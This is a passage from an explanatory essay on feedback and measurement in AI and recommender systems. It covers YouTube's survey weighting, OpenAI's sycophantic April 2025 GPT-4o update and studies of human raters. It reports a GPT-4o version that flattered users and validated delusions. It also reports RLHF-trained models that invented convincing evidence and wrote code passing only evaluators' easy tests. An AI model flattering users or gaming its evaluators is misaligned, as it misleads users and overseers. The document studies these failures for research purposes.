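Non-response can also change the ranking. Suppose two videos each satisfy half their viewers. For the first, satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer the survey. For the second, satisfied viewers answer three times as often as dissatisfied ones. The videos would score 50% and 75%, and the recommender would wrongly favour the second.

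Held-back answers can't reveal this error, because they come from the same self-selected people. A refinery would have a similar problem if its laboratory received samples mostly when the column was running well. Its model could predict every new laboratory result correctly and still be wrong about the rest of the product.

Google's researchers tried to correct the bias by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the predicted chance of getting it. For example, suppose two groups of viewers are the same size. In the first, 4% answer and 80% are satisfied. In the second, 1% answer and 40% are satisfied. The raw survey would show 72% satisfied, but weighting the first group's answers by 25 and the second group's by 100 gives the true figure of 60%.

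The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers within each group are equally likely to answer. In the earlier example, where the response rates were 3% and 1%, a model without data on who is satisfied predicts 2% for everyone. All the weights are equal, so the survey estimate stays at 75%. The researchers also capped the largest and smallest weights to keep the results stable, which left some bias. *USM* (2024) describes similar weighting on another platform.

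In a live test, the weighting reduced unsatisfying experiences in almost every group of users, especially among those who rarely answered surveys, but these experiences rose slightly among the users who answered most often. Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the overall reduction as significant but don't give its size.

A more direct check would be to choose a few hundred viewers at random and pay them to answer. If 90% answered and 52% of those were satisfied, the share satisfied among everyone chosen would be between 47% and 57%, depending on whether the rest were all dissatisfied or all satisfied. Payment might change some answers, but this would at least test the assumption behind the weights.

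### Viewers' satisfaction and YouTube's own standards

YouTube targets information quality as well as satisfaction. A viewer may give five stars to a video claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators, following published guidelines, judge the quality of information in a sample of videos, and another model extends their judgements to the rest. YouTube then demotes anything classed as "borderline", such as harmful misinformation that doesn't quite break its rules, even if viewers like it.

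YouTube says that this led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. It also says that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. It has not released the data that outsiders would need to check these figures or the 20% fall in views it reported, and the 70% figure depends on its own classification of which videos are borderline.

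YouTube's current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of two goals, and YouTube still lists survey answers among its signals. A single rating given just after viewing is only a proxy for long-term satisfaction. The Daily Dot's *YouTube's new prompt asking "does this feel like AI slop?" raises questions* (2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 YouTube began asking some viewers whether a video felt like "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content. The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* says the question supplements automated and human review. The question doesn't measure satisfaction, since a viewer may enjoy a video that was obviously made with AI.

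In October 2026 YouTube also said it would recommend fewer unoriginal videos in Shorts, its short-video feed. Romero (2026) points out in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* that cutting up other people's long videos is an easy way to get views. Like the change for borderline videos, this one limits what the recommender can gain by pleasing viewers.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

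In April 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short review, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

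The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

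Changes that are harmless individually can do this if their effects add up. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a plain one, and three changes raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. It still scores lower with any one change, but 0.2 higher with all three. If training uses β = 10, the odds of the flattering answer fall to about a fiftieth of their starting value with the largest change alone, but rise about sevenfold with all three. This is a simplified picture, since the real changes were not all rewards, but it shows why OpenAI needed to test the combined model.

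### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Training had already rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so it was likely to get them whether or not its answers had improved. The test was also too short to show how people would feel after weeks of flattery. In its first review, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

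*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that optional feedback has non-response bias even when users are randomly assigned in an A/B test. If flattery in the new version makes satisfied users more likely to press the thumbs-up button, that version gets more positive ratings even if no more users are satisfied.

The main sign of trouble came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times*, gives a less favourable account. Employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep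 them talking, and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The article also reports that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily.

The two accounts agree that the model had good test scores but made testers uneasy, and that OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

### Promised changes and later results

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an opt-in trial before launch, and explain even small updates. In the first review, OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

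OpenAI has since published sycophancy figures, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes those for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious sycophancy may eventually teach models a subtler kind. The score would then fall partly because the test misses the subtler kind.

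OpenAI continued to learn from user preferences. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question keeps training on how often users prefer the responses and when they switch models. It also trains on measured correctness, which flattery can't raise.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but it uses language models to grade its safety tests, so the scores are only as reliable as those models' agreement with experts. All these figures come from OpenAI. They describe how the models behave and don't show whether OpenAI keeps its promise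 to block a launch when testers object, even if the metrics look good.

### When the estimate and the check disagree

YouTube fits its satisfaction model to survey answers, so it uses a scarce measurement to interpret plentiful data on behaviour. OpenAI put a plentiful signal directly into the reward and considered the scarce expert check separately at the end. Keeping that check out of the reward was sensible, but a separate check is useful only if it can change the decision.

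A survey like YouTube's might not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because users who enjoy flattery might also give it five stars. YouTube's evaluators are more comparable to OpenAI's testers, since both judge by standards other than user approval. YouTube had decided in advance to demote videos classified as borderline, however popular they were. OpenAI's safety tests could also block a launch, but its testers' impressions of the model's personality could not.

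Plants also decide some of this in advance. Refinery engineers compare a new soft sensor with laboratory results before they let it control a column, and the EPA requires an emission monitor that fails its tests to pass them again. An equivalent rule for OpenAI would have kept the old model in service while testers made more comparisons. It would not have required OpenAI to cancel the update at the first complaint, since a single odd result may be noise.

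OpenAI would first have needed to turn the testers' impressions into a number. For instance, the testers could have compared the old and new versions in 100 conversations without knowing which was which. If the versions were equally good, the testers would have had only a 4% chance of preferring the old one 59 or more times. If they preferred it 65% of the time on average, they would have reached 59 in about 91% of such tests. OpenAI could have set the threshold of 59 before anyone saw the A/B results.

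In a plant, a laboratory and a soft sensor both estimate the same composition, and everyone agrees that the laboratory's method takes precedence. The comparison fails for a chatbot because experts and users may want different things from it. Experts shouldn't overrule users on every matter of taste, and some of the testers' objections were about style. The testers had a stronger claim on sycophancy, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

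Waiting would also have been less disruptive for OpenAI than withdrawing a soft sensor is for a refinery, because OpenAI could have left its working model in place. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that this model, the March version OpenAI later restored, had sycophancy problems of its own. A test that only compared the update with the March version could have missed any flattery the two shared.

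## When the human judgment used as the reference can itself be misled

OpenAI's testers noticed a fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update that users' ratings had not revealed. But careful human judgment can also be wrong, and training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for approval may learn to give answers that only seem right. Fuel laboratories also make errors, but these are small and their usual size is known, and a petrol sample doesn't adapt to the test.

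The research octane number, for example, measures how well a petrol resists knocking, a kind of uncontrolled burning in the engine. According to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Research Octane Number of Spark-Ignition Engine Fuel* (2026), refiners, fuel sellers and engine makers use it as a primary specification. Earlier editions of the test state that, for fuels rated between 90 and 100, two results from one operator testing the same fuel on the same engine should differ by more than 0.2 only about once in 20 pairs. For two different laboratories, the limit is about 0.7. Both limits are small compared with the difference between the 95 and 98 grades sold at European filling stations. Laboratories can also check their engines against reference materials, which a national group of laboratories tests to agree on their octane numbers (ASTM, 2024).

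### How far raters agree

People who rate AI outputs tend to agree with their own earlier ratings more than with other raters'. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again much later, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. The correlation between annotators was 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning.

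Experts also disagree with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring AI answers on one diagnostic task agreed 77% of the time. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct agreed 80% to 89% of the time, depending on which model had written the answers.

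These percentages include agreement by chance. One of the models in the German study gave correct answers only 13.6% of the time, and two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would agree on 76% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it averaged 0.61 across the five models.

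A model's apparent quality can depend on who rates it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the study's author judged the same 50 answers by the same criterion, without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians passed 52% and 70% of the answers, and the author passed 54%. A company that hired only one of the clinicians could report a pass rate that differed by 18 points depending on which one it chose.

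### Training that raised approval but not correctness

When raters disagree, we at least know that some of them are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a more serious problem, in which training makes wrong answers more convincing. They chose two tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness and human approval separately.

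For question answering, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, a model wrote a solution to a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could write their own tests and run the program. Evaluators in both tasks were paid more for correct judgments.

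Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time. They trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena and the other from people's judgments of arguments on this task. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. For 250 questions per task, evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

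| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

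True correctness barely increased. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in as much effort as before, still using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. After training, the programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

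### Why more labels don't remove a shared error

Suppose that each label equals the truth plus an error c that all labellers share, plus independent noise with variance σ². The average of n labels then has a mean squared error of

c² + σ²/n.

More labels reduce the second term, as repeated laboratory tests would, but leave c² as it was.

When most evaluators make the same mistake, majority voting makes that mistake more likely. With the general reward model, a wrong answer had, on average, a 70.2% chance of approval after training. If that chance were the same for every wrong answer and evaluators judged independently, a majority of five would approve 84% of them. Before training, the average chance was 46.7%, and under the same assumptions a majority of five would have approved 44%, slightly fewer than a single evaluator.

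The programming data suggest that evaluators did share errors. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with true correctness and 0.63 with one another. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been only 0.49², or 0.24. From these figures, the average verdict of n evaluators would correlate with the truth at

0.49/√(0.63 + 0.37/n).

That is 0.58 for five evaluators, and it never exceeds 0.62 however many take part.

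The earlier remedies for a bad reward model therefore don't help here. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, new labels improved the reward model because the simulated labeller was correct by definition. New labels from misled people would train the reward model to repeat their mistake. Prediction-powered inference would accurately estimate how many answers these people approve of, but not how many are correct. A drift monitor might also miss the problem, because the reward and the human grades would rise together.

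### The dispute over the experiment

Researchers dispute whether the same thing happens in ordinary training. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could judge how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it.

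They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the new model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the shortened passages.

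Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were intentional, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. But the paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these limits. The critics have the better case on that point, since a model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by being more persuasive.

The critique does not overturn the finding that people approved more of the wrong outputs. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model. For programming, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't test how much this mattered. They also accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' control experiment is consistent with this. When they rewarded true correctness instead, correctness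 improved and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less.

Later studies found similar effects in other settings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings that a language model, playing the customer, gave right after each conversation. People who then used the assistant rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before learning whether their purchases met their requirements, and 2.65 afterwards. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%. In that paper's shopping test, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

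*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) questioned whether labels reflect settled preferences. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, often praising the response they had turned down. A sensible written reason is therefore weak evidence that a label reflects a considered judgment, though the 91% is not an error rate for real labelling, where nobody swaps the answers.

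Wu also trained reward models with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 30% of the labels did much more damage when the pairs were close calls than when they were clear. Human labels are probably least reliable on close calls.

### Standards that change during grading

Raters can also change their minds about what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift, which they observed in nine practitioners who had built products with language models.

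The practitioners had to produce automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets and described each one. They used a tool, EvalGen, which suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each. The practitioners could edit the criteria, and they marked sample outputs good or bad. EvalGen then selected the checks that best matched their marks. Each person had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

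Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they often discovered their criteria by grading. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two people at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

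Changing a standard is learning when the outputs reveal something about the task that the rater hadn't considered, such as the hashtag question, which the original instructions didn't answer. Changing it only because the model keeps missing it, or because the rater is tired, is an error. The relaxed rule on proper nouns could be either. The first rule was too strict if users can tolerate an occasional wrong entity; otherwise, the participants had adjusted their standard to suit the model.

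A developer can test a change to the grading rule by asking for a reason that would still apply if a different model had written the outputs. Someone should then regrade the earlier outputs under the new rule, because otherwise the old and new grades measure different things. ASTM deals with a similar problem by dating each edition of its octane test, so a laboratory can state which edition it used.

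Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. They have good evidence that criteria change, but their study was small and short, and it didn't test whether the revised criteria were better.

### More time, better tools and repeated grading

Giving raters more time can improve the reference measurement if they use the time to find evidence they would otherwise miss. The correct answers in the question-answering task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't test whether longer time limits would have kept their evaluators from being misled, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

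Tools help when they check something that raters can't easily see. The programming evaluators could already run code, but in the pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full set had about 34. A tool would address that weakness directly by supplying difficult tests, not by running the same simple ones faster.

Blind regrading of the same items makes the measurement more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people score 50 research papers twice, and the rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.95 on the same papers, but the study warns that the model may have repeated the same bias more consistently. Regrading is still worth doing because it measures a rater's random error and can reveal a change in their standard.

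### Panels of raters

A panel improves accuracy only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. If each rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so some sentences evidently misled many raters at once.

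Experts can do better than other raters if they know something the others don't, but their agreement doesn't prove they are right. In the study of 50 medical answers, all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so agreement among the judges wouldn't prove they were right either. Adding people with different knowledge or access to different evidence is more likely to correct a shared error than adding more raters like the existing ones.

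### Outcomes checked later

The most direct way to improve the reference measurement is to wait for the outcome, because this replaces a prediction with an observation. Liang and colleagues also trained a version of their shopping assistant on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned whether the purchase met its needs. They tested both versions on 200 people.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Share who regretted buying |
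|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Immediate ratings hardly differed between the two. Training used simulated outcomes, which makes the method practical. The assistant couldn't improve its reward by making the customer too optimistic, because its words had no effect on whether the product met the customer's needs. But a simulator that was wrong about those outcomes would pass its errors on to the assistant.

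Measuring real outcomes can be very expensive. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas written either by experts or by a language model. Each project took 103 hours on average and cost about $2,700 in pay, excluding computing and reviews. Before the work began, reviewers scored the AI ideas higher on average than the human ones, 5.4 against 4.6 out of 10. Afterwards, blind reviewers gave the AI projects an average of 3.4 and the human ones 4.0. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas, but the final difference between the groups was not significant when each project counted once. Even with real results, reviewers had to judge how good the research was.

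### AI assistance

AI assistance can improve accuracy, but the results depend on what raters see. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, better than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

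Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people checking those 280 sentences also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. Raters can check evidence for themselves, but seeing a verdict makes it easy to copy the AI's answer instead. If the AI fact-checker has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the sentence, raters who copy its verdicts pick up errors that the model also makes.

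As raters improved with practice, seeing the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the AI's conclusions made them less accurate. Developers who give raters an AI assistant therefore need to keep comparing assisted and unassisted raters on items whose answers the developers know.
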